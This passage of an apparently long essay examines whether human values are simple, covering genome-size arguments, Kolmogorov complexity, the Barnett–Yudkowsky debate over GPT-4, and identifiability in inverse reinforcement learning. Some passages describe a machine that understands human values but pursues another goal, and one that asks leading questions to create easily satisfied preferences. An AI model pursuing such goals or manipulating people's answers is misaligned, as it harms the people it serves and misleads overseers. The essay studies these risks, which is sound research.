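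Six billion bits is a very loose limit on the complexity of inborn values. It would fill 250,000 pages of Python, so the size of the genome alone doesn't refute the claim about Frankena's list. *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (Alex Turner, 2022) makes a stronger argument for short innate values by considering what genes can specify.

Turner starts with an engineer who wants a machine to value trees. The machine will learn its own concept of a tree during training, but the engineer can't know beforehand which parts of the network will hold the concept or in what form. So the engineer can't write a program before training that reads off the machine's estimate of the number of trees. The same problem applies to the genome, which is fixed before the brain learns anything. Turner infers that genes can't build a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about death,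 cheating on a partner or falling for a scam.

Genes can use sensory signals because nerve cells in the eye are in predictable places. They might build a simple detector for cute faces and connect it to a reward. Turner concludes that genes directly specify relatively simple machinery, such as the brain's learning systems and their settings, and that most human values and biases develop from this machinery during life.

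Some commenters object that genes might be able to reach a learned concept after all. One imagines a genome that stores a few compressed pictures of trees and, once the brain has developed, identifies the nerve cell that responds to them most strongly. Another points to imprinting. A duckling needs only an inborn tendency to follow a large moving thing nearby, and it then learns to recognise its mother in detail. If the first large moving thing is a person, the duckling follows the person. A third notes that animals regulated hunger and other bodily needs long before they had complex brains, so genes could attach new learning to the older signals for those needs.

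In 2022, Turner estimated about an 8% chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events, and he later lowered this to 3%. His critics would put it much higher, but their proposals also use short descriptions, such as a few pictures or a crude cue, to pick out a complicated concept that the brain learns for itself. On either view, the inherited part can be much shorter than the resulting values.

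Another objection is that twin studies find that genes explain part of the variation in people's biases, which seems to suggest that the biases are inborn. Turner replies that mathematical ability is heritable too, although evolution surely never built in mathematics. Genes may instead affect how well certain brain regions learn.

### Why a short learning rule can produce long values

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes innate drives from learned desires. In a comment on *The heritability of human values*, an essay critical of views like Turner's, he guesses that the inborn reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code to describe, while everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions. At 60 characters a line, 5,000 lines take 2.4 million bits, and a billion lines take 480 billion bits, 80 times what the genome can hold.

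The extra bits can come from experience. Let G be the genome, E everything that happens to a person, and V the values the person ends up with. If development is a process that turns G and E into V, then, up to a constant that covers the process itself,

K(V) ≤ K(G) + K(E).

A small K(G) therefore doesn't make K(V) small, since a lifetime of experience takes an enormous number of bits to describe. Training a language model is similar. The training code may be a few thousand lines long, but the resulting network can take trillions of bits to describe because it contains so much information from the training data that isn't in the code.

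Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, stresses how much of this learning happens within each life. The animals of one generation together perform many billions of learning steps, and what they learn is lost when they die. The brain has room for the results. Byrnes counts roughly 100 trillion connections between nerve cells, which at even one bit each would hold more than 16,000 times as much information as the genome.

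Most of what people learn is presumably not about values. If people who grow up in very different surroundings end up wanting much the same things, those shared wants must come from the genome and from what nearly all lives have in common, such as having a body and depending on other people. One critic of Turner argues that most human values are inborn because people are broadly very similar to each other.

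It is easy to overestimate how similar people are, though. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. In 1966, Marshall Segall and colleagues reported tests of the illusion in 16 societies. American undergraduates judged the lines equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other, while San foragers of the Kalahari were not fooled. If something as basic as judging length depends on where people grow up, values that look universal within one society may not be.

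The argument from a short generator is more convincing as a claim about K(R|D). Books, recordings and surveys contain a great deal of information about typical human lives. Someone who had these records, along with a description of the innate drives and the brain's learning rule, could in principle work out what people tend to end up wanting. That description might take only a few million bits. The computation would be gigantic, because it would amount to simulating people growing up.

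Even this simulation would produce people with biases as well as wants. A person's genome and life experience produce the brain that generates the policy π, so a short description of them puts a low upper bound on K(π). Separating wants from errors takes a further K(R|π) bits. The genome argument doesn't bound K(R|π) unless evolution or upbringing also determines how people would judge one another's mistakes.

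### What language models changed

GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in March 2023, gave reasonable answers to most everyday ethical questions and usually did what people meant rather than what they literally asked. Barnett argued later that year that this should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He granted that they had never doubted a very intelligent machine would understand human values. But he found many passages in which they treated specifying those values as a separate hard problem, that of producing an explicit function that tells valuable outcomes from others about as reliably as a person does.

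Barnett thought GPT-4 was on its way to being such a function. GPT-4 answered questions about human values when asked, whereas a machine might understand those values but lie about them or stay silent. He gave no measured accuracy, but judged that GPT-4's fidelity was approaching an average human's. He offered to bet against anyone who doubted that later models would match people at telling good outcomes from bad.

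One participant restated Barnett's argument in terms of bits, and Barnett called the summary reasonably accurate. According to the summary, a programmer no longer has to write out human values, because one line of code can ask GPT what is good. If the question has 40 characters, it takes 320 bits. This is a claim about K(R|M), so K(R) could still be enormous. Barnett has since said that he wasn't arguing that human values are simple, only that people now have a usable representation of them that is easy to specify.

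GPT-4's success is weak evidence that values are simple. One commenter estimates that GPT-4 is about 1,000 times the size of the human genome, so it has ample room for very complicated values along with everything else it has learned. The commenter would be surprised if a model much smaller than the genome represented human values accurately. Such a model would put a real upper limit on K(R), at least for the level of accuracy it reached.

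A critic replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a very short program, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. Others found the comparison unfair, because the person on the phone is slow and doesn't know the context of the decision, while a machine could constantly consult a built-in language model. That is a practical advantage, but the critic is right that the shortness of the question proves little. The person or the model supplies nearly all the content, and the question picks out R only if the answers are correct.

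Wrong answers add to K(R|M), since a complete description has to correct them. Suppose R settles a million yes-or-no questions with no pattern that would allow a shorter description, so that writing out the answers takes a million bits. If a model answers 95% of them correctly and its errors are scattered at random, the corrections take about 286,000 bits. At 99% they take about 81,000. Given the 320-bit question, the model gets most answers right, but an exact description of R could still be long. Whether the remaining errors matter again depends on fragility, and a machine that searches hard for the highest-scoring outcome may select the cases that the model wrongly scores as excellent.

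Researchers also disagree about what counts as a correct answer. By human values, Barnett means roughly the judgements that ordinary people would make. Several MIRI researchers mean what people would want after learning more and reflecting for a long time, an ideal that Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition. A model can match people's present judgements and still be wrong about what they would want after that reflection. Present judgements are also part of the policy π, so predicting them perfectly doesn't separate what people want from the mistakes they make.

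### Knowing values and pursuing them

Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that he had never expected a superintelligent machine to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He says the hard part is getting human values into a machine's preferences, and that having them in its predictions doesn't achieve this. He compares progress in prediction to making better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The bearings might well be part of such a machine if anyone could build one, but making them smoother is no reason for optimism about building it.

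MIRI's 2017 agenda uses contraception to illustrate the gap between understanding a goal and adopting it. People can understand that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it led to reproduction, and still use contraceptives. A machine could similarly understand what its designers intended and have no inclination to do it.

Yudkowsky thinks complexity makes this second problem worse, because putting something very detailed into a machine's preferences is harder and more dangerous than putting in a single bit. Barnett takes no position on how hard it is to make a machine care about the right function. They could therefore agree about K(R|M) and still disagree just as much about the overall danger.

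Some participants doubt that the line between knowing human values and pursuing them is so clear in current systems. One asks what evidence there is that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and has none of its own. Another points out that engineers often start from a copy of the language model when they build a reward model, the network that scores the language model's answers during training. The reward model can then use what the language model has learned about human values. This makes it easier to train on a good approximation of R, although a machine trained on accurate scores may still learn to pursue something else that earned high scores in training.

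For complexity penalties, a short K(R|M) doesn't matter by itself. As a model of the world improves, everything in it becomes easier to specify, including goals that nobody wants a machine to have. Suppose that human values take 10,000 bits to specify with a poor model and an unwanted goal takes 9,900. With a better model, the two might take 200 and 100 bits. The description of human values is now 50 times shorter, but it is still 100 bits longer than that of the unwanted goal. If both goals lead to equally good behaviour in training, an Occam-style prior therefore favours the unwanted one by 2^100 to 1, as it did before.

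## What simplicity can settle once a model of human choice is fixed

A complexity penalty can be much more useful to an observer who has already fixed a planner, or model of how people turn wants into actions, because only the reward function is then unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs depend on a free choice of planner. With the planner fixed, the observer can no longer explain behaviour by supposing that the person ignores their reward function or pursues its opposite.

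The usual choice is a noisily rational planner. A noisily rational person may take any action, but takes better ones more often. The probability of action a in situation s is

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/λ).

Q(s, a) is the immediate reward for the action plus the discounted value of what the person can expect afterwards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount factor γ, which is between 0 and 1. A larger λ means more random choices. λ is the inverse of β in MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness.

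Suppose λ is 1 and someone choosing a single dinner takes cake 73% of the time and salad 27% of the time. The reward for cake must then exceed the reward for salad by ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. The reversed reward function would predict cake 27% of the time, and a reward of zero for everything would predict it 50% of the time. Neither matches the observed behaviour, although both fitted it perfectly when the planner was free to vary.

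Assuming that people are roughly rational can work well in practice. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning they know of, in which researchers estimated travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

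### Rewards that behaviour cannot separate

When one choice leads to another, an action may be attractive in itself or because of where it leads. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly how much ambiguity this causes. Let V(s) be the value of being in situation s. For a noisily rational person, λ log π(a|s) equals Q(s, a) − V(s). Writing out Q and rearranging gives

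R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)],

where s′ is the next situation and E is the average over what it might be. The policy supplies the first term but says nothing about V. Cao and colleagues prove that any choice of V gives a reward function that produces the same policy, and that no other reward functions do. With n situations and k actions in each, there are nk rewards to find. The probabilities in each situation add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n free.

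Any two of these reward functions differ by potential shaping. To shape a reward function, one picks a number Φ(s) for each situation, called its potential, and sets

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)].

Along any path, the potential subtracted at one step cancels the potential added at the next. The total discounted reward therefore changes only by the potential of the starting situation, which the person's choices do not affect.

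As an example with three states, suppose a person at home takes either the left road to a café or the right road to a gym, and then always returns home. Let λ be 1 and γ be 0.5. The table gives three reward functions and the behaviour each predicts.

| | Account A | Account B | Account C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for taking the left road | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Reward for taking the right road | 0 | 1 | 0 |
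| Reward for time at the café | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Reward for time at the gym | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Chance of taking the left road | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Chance of the left road if the destinations swap | 27% | 73% | 99% |
| Chance of the left road if γ is 0.9 | 86% | 73% | 35% |

In every account, a trip to the café is worth 2 and a trip to the gym is worth 1. The café trip's value is half of 4 in account A, comes from the road alone in account B, and is 3 minus half of 2 in account C. Potentials of −4 for the café and −2 for the gym turn A into B, and potentials of −6 and 0 turn A into C. The person in account A likes the café best, while the person in account C dislikes it and goes there for the walk. Whether an assistant should offer a lift therefore depends on which account is true.

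Some predictions don't depend on which account is correct. If somebody offered a prize worth 1 for taking the right road, all three accounts would predict that the person takes each road half the time. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that important classes of prediction don't depend on how one resolves the ambiguity, although others do.

Kang has recently restated the result as an equivalence: two reward functions give the same noisily rational policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping. He traces this equivalence to the econometricians Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends identifiability results from finite sets of situations and actions to general sets, including continuous ones.

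### More environments or more assumptions

An observer can reduce the ambiguity by watching behavior under the same reward function in different conditions. The three accounts of the walker predict different choices if the roads swap destinations or the person becomes more patient. Cao and colleagues prove that two policies can be enough if the two agents share a reward function but differ in their discount factors or in what their actions lead to, and the two problems are "value-distinguishing". Then either the policies determine the reward function up to an added constant, or no single reward function fits both.

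*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of shaping. Two environments fail to identify the reward if non-constant potentials, which may differ between the environments, can shape it in the same way in both. Swapping the roads therefore doesn't fully identify the reward, because a potential that treats the café and the gym alike changes the rewards in the same way before and after the swap. If account A is true, the swap shows that neither road is better in itself and that the café is worth 2 more than the gym, but not whether the person likes going out at all. If the person could also stay at home, watching them with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 would settle that too.

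The two environments also need to differ enough. In the example, the observer finds the difference in reward between the café and the gym by dividing the change in the log odds by the change in γ. Suppose the observer gets the log odds wrong by 0.02, or about 0.4 percentage points in the chance of taking the left road. The estimated difference is then wrong by only 0.05 if γ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, but by 2, as much as the true difference, if γ rises only to 0.51.

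Some environments reveal more about a reward function than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grids with the same features but different layouts. Feedback from one grid yields a reward function that works in both, but even unlimited feedback from the other leaves an ambiguity that can cause failures in the first. Rawat and Rust credit *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with a proof that sufficiently varied environments can guarantee a reward function that transfers to new ones, even if they don't fully identify it.

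The alternative is to assume more about the reward function. Econometricians often assume they know the reward for one "anchor" action in each situation. In a well-known model of when a bus company replaces its engines, the anchor is replacement, whose cost the model specifies in advance. Kang proves that the policy then determines every other reward, and calls the assumption a normalisation because it doesn't limit which behaviour the model can fit. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a model with the wrong anchor can fit the behaviour perfectly and still give wrong rewards and wrong predictions about new conditions.

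The walker example shows how both can be right. Suppose an observer sets the rewards for the café, the gym and the right road to zero. The left road must then be worth 1, which fits the 73% exactly. But if account A is true and the roads swap destinations, the observer will still predict that the person takes the left road 73% of the time, when the actual rate will be only 27%.

Another common assumption is that rewards depend only on where the person is, not on the action. This would exclude accounts B and C. Cao and colleagues also show that assuming the reward function stays the same over time can help when the person faces a known deadline. The person's choices change as the deadline approaches, because fewer future rewards remain, so each date provides some of the information that a second environment would. If the person's actions differ enough in their effects, the policy then determines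 the reward function up to a constant.

### Picking the simplest equivalent reward

A complexity penalty is another way to choose among the equivalent reward functions. One of these functions sets V to zero everywhere and rewards each action by λ log π(a|s), so it copies the policy, much as the greedy reward function did. In a town with thousands of junctions, it needs separate numbers for each junction, while a function that rewards only arriving at the café needs one number. If the person really is a noisily rational café-goer, preferring the simpler function recovers a fact about what they want.

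Some familiar methods already favour simple reward functions. One of the earliest IRL methods picks the reward function that makes the observed behaviour beat its alternatives by the widest margin. Rawat and Rust report a 2007 result showing that this is equivalent to choosing the most probable reward function under a prior that favours sparse ones, meaning those with few non-zero numbers.

Sparsity may not pick out a single answer. Four reward functions with only one non-zero number give the walker's 73%: 1 for the left road, −1 for the right road, 2 for the café, or −2 for the gym. Penalising the total size of the numbers instead favours the roads over the destinations, but only because a later reward must be larger to affect the choice equally. If the observer lists only places as features, the person seems to care about places, and likewise for roads.

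*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) uses simplicity for a harder version of the problem, in which a noisily rational person's reward function may change at every step before a known deadline. The paper considers two kinds of simplicity. In the first, the reward function changes only a few times, so most of the step-to-step changes are zero (sparsity). In the second, each step's reward function is a mixture of the same few basic patterns, so a table of the reward functions with one column per step has low rank.

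For rewards that seldom change, their algorithm works backwards from the last step. It keeps one reward function as long as some choice of the free values V lets that function explain the policy, and starts a new one only when no choice works. Each stretch therefore reaches as far back as possible, so no other solution can have fewer changes. Shehab and colleagues prove this and show that the algorithm runs in polynomial time, although finding the sparsest solution is hard in general. The true reward function may still have changed more often than the algorithm's solution does.

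Minimising the rank, which is the number of the table's singular values that aren't zero, is also hard. So for mixtures of patterns they minimise the nuclear norm, a standard substitute that adds up the singular values. This makes the problem tractable, but without the same guarantee of finding the simplest answer.

The test of the first method used a simulated agent that moved around a 25-cell grid for 50 steps and whose reward function changed five times at random moments. The score in the table measures how well the recovered stretches of time match the true ones, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. The results are averages over ten reward functions.

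| Data | Score | Changes found (true number: 5) |
|---|---|---|
| The exact policy | 1.000 | 5.0 |
| 8,000,000 runs | 1.000 | 5.0 |
| 2,000,000 runs | 0.881 | 4.1 |
| 1,000,000 runs | 0.726 | 3.5 |
| 200,000 runs | 0.393 | 1.1 |

With less data, the method finds a simpler reward function than the true one. Shehab and colleagues reasonably present this as explaining uncertain data with a simpler model, but that model misses most of the changes. Eight million runs also contain 400 million choices, far more than any human record. Collecting that many at 20 choices a day would take about 55,000 years.

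In their second experiment, the true reward was a changing mixture of two patterns, one for reaching a home cell and one for reaching water. The low-rank method recovered both patterns from the exact policy. The experimenters then used the recovered rewards to predict behaviour in two altered grids, one with barriers and one with cells that were hard to leave. The table gives log-likelihoods, and values closer to zero mean better predictions.

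| Source of the predictions | Barriers | Sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| The true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| The low-rank method | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| An earlier method for changing rewards | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| A method that assumes a constant reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| The old policy, unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |

The low-rank method came close to the true reward in both grids. In the grid with barriers, the two rival methods did worse than assuming the agent would keep behaving as before. This is good evidence that the right kind of simplicity can recover a reward that works under new conditions. But the experimenters had built the true reward from two patterns, so they knew a low-rank answer was available. If a person's wants change a little every day, the reward function with the fewest changes will be wrong even if the algorithm finds it efficiently.

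In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) choose among the equivalent reward functions by least squares rather than sparsity. They say that this selects a representative reward function but does not remove the underlying ambiguity.

### A mistake repeated every evening

All of these results assume the observer has the right planner. Suppose a person comes home to a dark flat with two switches by the door, the left one for the hall light and the right one for a light outside. They want the hall light, but the switches in their old flat were the other way round, so on 95% of evenings they press the right one first.

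An observer who assumes that the person is noisily rational and that they know the wiring will conclude that they want the outside light. With λ at 1, a reward of ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, for the outside light and zero for the hall light fits the first presses exactly. The true reward function also has just one non-zero number, 2.9 for the hall light, but to fit the presses it needs a planner that includes the person's false belief about the switches. A complexity penalty therefore gives the observer no reason to prefer the truth, and may count against it if the false belief takes extra bits to describe. An assistant that acted on the observer's conclusion would turn on the outside light when the person wanted the hall light.

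A second environment may make things worse. Suppose an electrician swaps the wires and the person, still following the old habit, presses the right switch on 95% of evenings. If the observer allows rewards for pressing switches as well as for lights, only one reward function fits both environments perfectly, apart from added constants. It gives the person a reward of 2.9 for pressing the right switch and none for either light. This reward function is sparse, but it is wrong about what the person wants.

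If the observer allows rewards only for lights, no constant reward function fits both environments, which could alert the observer to a problem with the planner. But an observer who lets rewards change over time, and prefers as few changes as possible, would find an explanation with one change, in which the person stopped wanting the outside light and started wanting the hall light on the day the electrician came.

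By Cao and colleagues' first theorem, any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is noisily rational for some reward function. So in a single environment, if rewards can depend on both situation and action, a perfect fit to a person's behavior is no evidence that the person is noisily rational.

More data alone can't correct the planner. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study reward functions that are weighted sums of known features, and prove that the squared error in the estimated weights falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Their guarantee holds even if no such reward function explains the behaviour, but the error is then the distance from the best-fitting weights, not from what the person wants. With ten times as many evenings of data, the observer of the light switches would estimate the reward for the outside light more precisely.

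## Which normative assumptions are needed and where they could come from

The observer of the light switches went wrong by assuming that the person knew the wiring. A neighbour who watched the same evenings would probably guess the truth, because people who come home to a dark flat usually want the hall light, and people who have just moved often reach for the wrong switch. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems apply to human observers too, so nobody could work out what a friend wants from behaviour and simplicity alone. Yet people constantly work out what their friends want, and they often agree with one another. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some further beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these beliefs normative assumptions.

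In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong notes that most observers agree about when another person is angry, and most agree that drink impairs judgement. This agreement is good evidence that people share some assumptions, but not that the assumptions are correct, since people can share a mistake.

### How many bits the assumptions take

In his exchange with Kokotajlo, Armstrong said that two bits would rule out the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs. But other pairs that are almost as bad would remain, such as splices that use one degenerate pair in some situations and a different one in the rest. Each way of dividing up the situations gives six splices. If 1,000 simple rules for dividing them take about 10 bits each, there are 6,000 such pairs, none much longer than the originals.

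A short general rule could exclude many pairs at once. For example, requiring the planner to respond to the reward function in every situation would remove the indifferent pair and every combination that uses it. But it would also remove the intended account of the salad and the cake, in which the person takes cake in the evening regardless of the scores. The rule would need an exception for temptation, and presumably others for habits, reflexes and panic. Nobody knows how many bits the rule would take with all the necessary exceptions.

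A long set of assumptions might still be acceptable under a complexity penalty if it works for everyone. *Figuring out what Alice wants* makes this argument for learning how people interpret one another, rather than learning one person's values directly. Suppose the shared assumptions take a million bits and each person's peculiarities take another 1,000. Describing 1,000 people would take about a billion bits if the assumptions were repeated for each person, but only 2 million if they were stated once.

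### A list of known biases

Some assumptions can come from the mistakes that psychologists have already described. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models people as planners prone to two of these mistakes, false beliefs and inconsistency over time, and uses Bayes' rule to infer a person's biases and preferences together.

They model inconsistency as hyperbolic discounting. A reward R that arrives after t steps feels worth R/(1 + kt), where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1, a doughnut is worth 5 and a meal at a vegetarian restaurant is worth 10. The doughnut shop is three steps from home. The restaurant is five steps from home by a road that passes the shop, or six by a road that avoids it.

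At home, the doughnut feels worth 5/4 (1.25) and the meal 10/6 (1.67), so the walker prefers the meal. At the shop door, the doughnut feels worth 5 and the meal, now two steps away, only 3.33. A naive walker doesn't foresee this change, so they take the short road and eat a doughnut. A sophisticated walker foresees it, compares a doughnut by the short road (1.25) with the meal by the long road (10/7, or 1.43), and takes the long road. Someone with a constant discount factor would never change their mind on the way, because each step multiplies the values of both options by the same factor.

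| Planner | Road | Where the walker eats |
|---|---|---|
| Constant discount factor of 0.8 | Short | Restaurant |
| Hyperbolic and naive | Short | Doughnut shop |
| Hyperbolic and sophisticated | Long | Restaurant |

All three walkers have the same reward function. An observer who assumed a constant discount factor might conclude that the naive walker likes doughnuts best and that the sophisticated walker enjoys the longer road. An observer who considered all three planners could find the right reward function for each walker. The sophisticated planner also fits the person who asks the kitchen to refuse any later change from salad to cake.

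The list includes a judgement that the observer can't infer from the walker's choices. Economists usually treat a constant discount factor as part of what someone wants, since there is nothing obviously mistaken about preferring things sooner. Here, the observer treats hyperbolic discounting as a source of error and takes the undiscounted numbers, 5 and 10, as the walker's real preferences. Measuring the shape of the discount curve in experiments can't settle whether to give more weight to what the walker prefers at home or at the shop door.

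False beliefs raise a similar issue. Suppose the observer of the light switches thinks beforehand that 99% of people who come home to a dark flat want the hall light, and that 10% of people who have recently moved mix up the switches. Over many evenings, the person nearly always presses the right-hand switch first, which controls the outside light. Either the person wants the hall light and has mixed up the switches (0.99 × 0.10), or wants the outside light and has not (0.01 × 0.90). The odds are 11 to 1 in favour of a mix-up. If the observer had thought people equally likely to want either light, the same presses would have given odds of 9 to 1 against a mix-up.

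Some planners in this tradition represent limited effort rather than a particular bias. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues model people as alternating between planning and acting. An observer using this model can recognise a person's goal even when their actions lead to failure, and so can offer help in time.

Any list of biases will be incomplete. Armstrong and Mindermann mention hundreds, and an observer will misread any error that isn't listed. They also consider a more principled approach, which treats many biases as the best use of limited computing power in the environment where humans evolved. That could supply a prior over planners without a separate entry for each bias. However, it assumes that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which is certainly false, and it seems extremely hard in practice.

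### Learning the planner from examples

An observer could try to learn the planner instead of listing biases. One way is to watch people do tasks where the observer already knows the reward. If someone asks the person in the dark flat to turn on the hall light, and the person presses the switch for the outside light, the observer learns that the person confuses the two switches and can allow for this on ordinary evenings. This gets around the difficulty that a person normally has one reward function, which the observer never sees. But it assumes that people pursue the goals they are given and make the same mistakes when pursuing their own.

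A second way is to start from a noisily rational planner and adjust it to fit the person's behaviour. The starting planner serves as the assumption, because many planners can fit the behaviour equally well and the learner tends to find one close to where it began. Armstrong and Mindermann call an early version of this work a promising first try.

In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues published tests of both ideas on simulated agents with known biases. Learning the planner could recover a better reward function than assuming the wrong bias. However, a neural network could learn only an approximate planner, and the loss from that approximation was much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, machines would need a compromise between flexible learning and explicit knowledge of human biases. The approximation loss might shrink as learned planners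 improve, but better planners would not remove the need for either assumption.

### Looking inside the algorithm

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems concern an observer who knows only what a person does. An observer who can also see how the person reaches a decision has more evidence. *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences* introduced a case that Armstrong later used to explore this possibility.

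Alice is playing Texas hold'em, a form of poker, against Bob. Each player has two private cards and shares five on the table. Alice's two kings give her a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only with a pair of tens. That is just one of the 990 pairs of cards he could hold, but he has been betting with great confidence, which suggests that he may have it. Alice must either call, which means matching his bet and comparing hands, or fold and give up the money already staked.

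*Figuring out what Alice wants part II* considers four possibilities. Alice may want money, or she may want Bob and hope that winning will put him in a good mood. In either case, she may estimate her chance of winning from the cards, which gives a very high estimate, or from Bob's behaviour, which gives a low one.

| Alice's estimate comes from | Her rule | What she does | What she seems to want |
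|---|---|---|---|
| The cards | Call if she will probably win | Calls | Money |
| Bob's behaviour | Call if she will probably win | Folds | Money |
| The cards | Call if she will probably lose | Folds | Bob |
| Bob's behaviour | Call if she will probably lose | Calls | Bob |

If Alice calls, her action is consistent with opposite goals. Someone who could read her algorithm could tell which goal she has by seeing which estimate she uses and whether she calls when her estimated chance of winning is above or below 50%.

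Armstrong accepts that, in practice, we could learn what she wants from her behaviour elsewhere, such as how she responds when Bob flirts with her or what she does if she sees his cards. He says this works only because we already assume a great deal about how people behave when they are in love or want money. Without those assumptions, an agent could want Bob and yet act in every situation exactly like someone who wants money, though such an agent would not seem human to us.

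Reading the algorithm also requires knowing what its internal variables mean. Suppose one variable changes with how confident Bob looks, and a programmer has labelled it "chance that Alice wins". The label doesn't prove that the variable represents that belief. If Alice thinks Bob bluffs whenever he looks confident, the same number may represent the opposite belief, and a fold that looked like an attempt to save money would be an attempt to lose.

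*Figuring out what Alice wants part II* suggests checking how the variable behaves. If it estimates Alice's chance of winning, it should rise when she has better cards and change in the right direction after Bob reveals his hand. These checks are sensible, but they assume that Alice learns competently. In another of Armstrong's examples, Alice plays Codenames, where one partner gives a one-word clue and the other guesses which card it refers to. Bob says "aquatic", meaning the card "dolphin", and Alice picks "New York". Her understanding of how Bob connects words is wrong, and it gets worse every round.

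She may be trying to win with a terrible model of Bob, or she may be trying to lose. We can't tell which from the model's record of errors. Armstrong would look at how the rest of her mind uses the model. If it becomes active whenever she sees Bob or thinks about him, it is reasonable to call it a model of Bob, and then her wrong guess looks like a failure rather than a choice.

This evidence is promising because it can separate accounts that no amount of behaviour would. But using it means replacing assumptions about planners with assumptions about which internal states count as beliefs and which as wants. It is also much easier to apply to a ten-line poker program than to a brain. Armstrong suggests that brain scans can partly show how people handle particular concepts, though he has called using neuroscience for this purpose mainly science fiction for now.

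### Asking people what counts as a mistake

Armstrong later developed these ideas into a research agenda for constructing a utility function from a person's own judgements. His basic unit is a partial preference, a comparison within a person's mental model of a situation between two options that differ in one respect, such as "I wish I were rich rather than poor". He says explicitly that treating these judgements as components of what someone wants is itself a normative assumption, and that nothing in the universe forces us to make it.

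The observer collects partial preferences by asking short hypothetical questions, and weights each by how strongly the person holds it. It then groups similar preferences and generalises them to new situations with ordinary machine-learning methods. A complexity penalty plays its usual role at this stage, because the learner is fitting a pattern to noisy judgements that somebody has already decided to count as evidence.

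People also have preferences about their preferences, and Armstrong uses these to change the weights. Suppose the person at dinner gives cake a weight of 3 in the evening and salad a weight of 2, but also wishes they didn't give in to temptation. If that wish halves the weight of cake, salad wins by 2 to 1.5. If it reduces the weight by only a tenth, cake still wins. The result therefore depends on how strong the wish is and how much it should reduce the weight, and the size of that reduction needs a justification.

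A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay argued that statements such as "if I were more rational, I would be exercising right now" already show how to separate what people want from the errors they make. Armstrong replied that such a statement is only more behaviour. Someone still has to decide whether the speaker is truthful and what the words refer to. An observer that treats people's sincere complaints about themselves as evidence of error is making a normative assumption, though a fairly modest one.

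The judgements themselves are unstable. Besides the effects of culture and question order, Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people have blind spots about their own biases. Suppose the order of two questions changes a person's verdict in 100,000 of a million situations. Specifying the right verdict separately for each one could take 100,000 bits. A rule such as "always ask the more general question first" would settle them all in a few dozen words, but the rule would be arbitrary, so a short normative assumption isn't necessarily well founded.

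Asking questions can also create new preferences. A machine rewarded for satisfying the preferences it finds would have an incentive to ask leading questions that produce easily satisfied preferences. Armstrong therefore limits the questions to ones that disturb the person as little as possible, and wants to remove the machine's incentive to influence the answers.

In the discussion of *Figuring out what Alice wants*, one commenter objects that the methods people use to infer each other's preferences are just as hard to identify as the preferences. Armstrong agrees that extracting these methods is no easier, but he believes it's possible with evidence from inside the brain. The commenter adds that when you think about a friend, your brain models that friend's likes and dislikes, so an observer that collected every judgement of "better" and "worse" in your head would have to know which ones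 are yours. The commenter still considers the approach the most promising one available for learning values.

### What a wrong assumption costs

All of these sources can supply an assumption that is slightly wrong, so it matters how much a small error distorts the inferred preferences. Suppose a driver leaves the road once in every thousand trips because of sneezing, and would otherwise do so once in a million. An observer who assumes noisy rationality with λ = 1 and doesn't know about sneezing infers that staying on the road is worth ln(999), or 6.9, more than leaving it, when the right figure is 13.8. The observer's planner is wrong about fewer than one trip in a thousand, but this error halves the estimated importance of staying on the road.

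Joey Hong and colleagues proved in 2022 that small, carefully chosen departures from the assumed model of human behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also found conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, which is a good reason to keep improving such models. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate worked out exactly how far behaviour may depart from the standard models before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. They were more pessimistic, concluding that even very mild misspecification can cause large errors.

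An observer who assumes a slightly wrong discount factor can misread a person's preferences. Suppose a person refuses to pay 100 now for 107 next year. If their discount factor is 0.90, the later payment is worth about 96 to them, so the refusal makes sense. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.95 thinks the payment is worth about 102 to them and has to explain the refusal another way, perhaps by supposing that the person dislikes money from this source.

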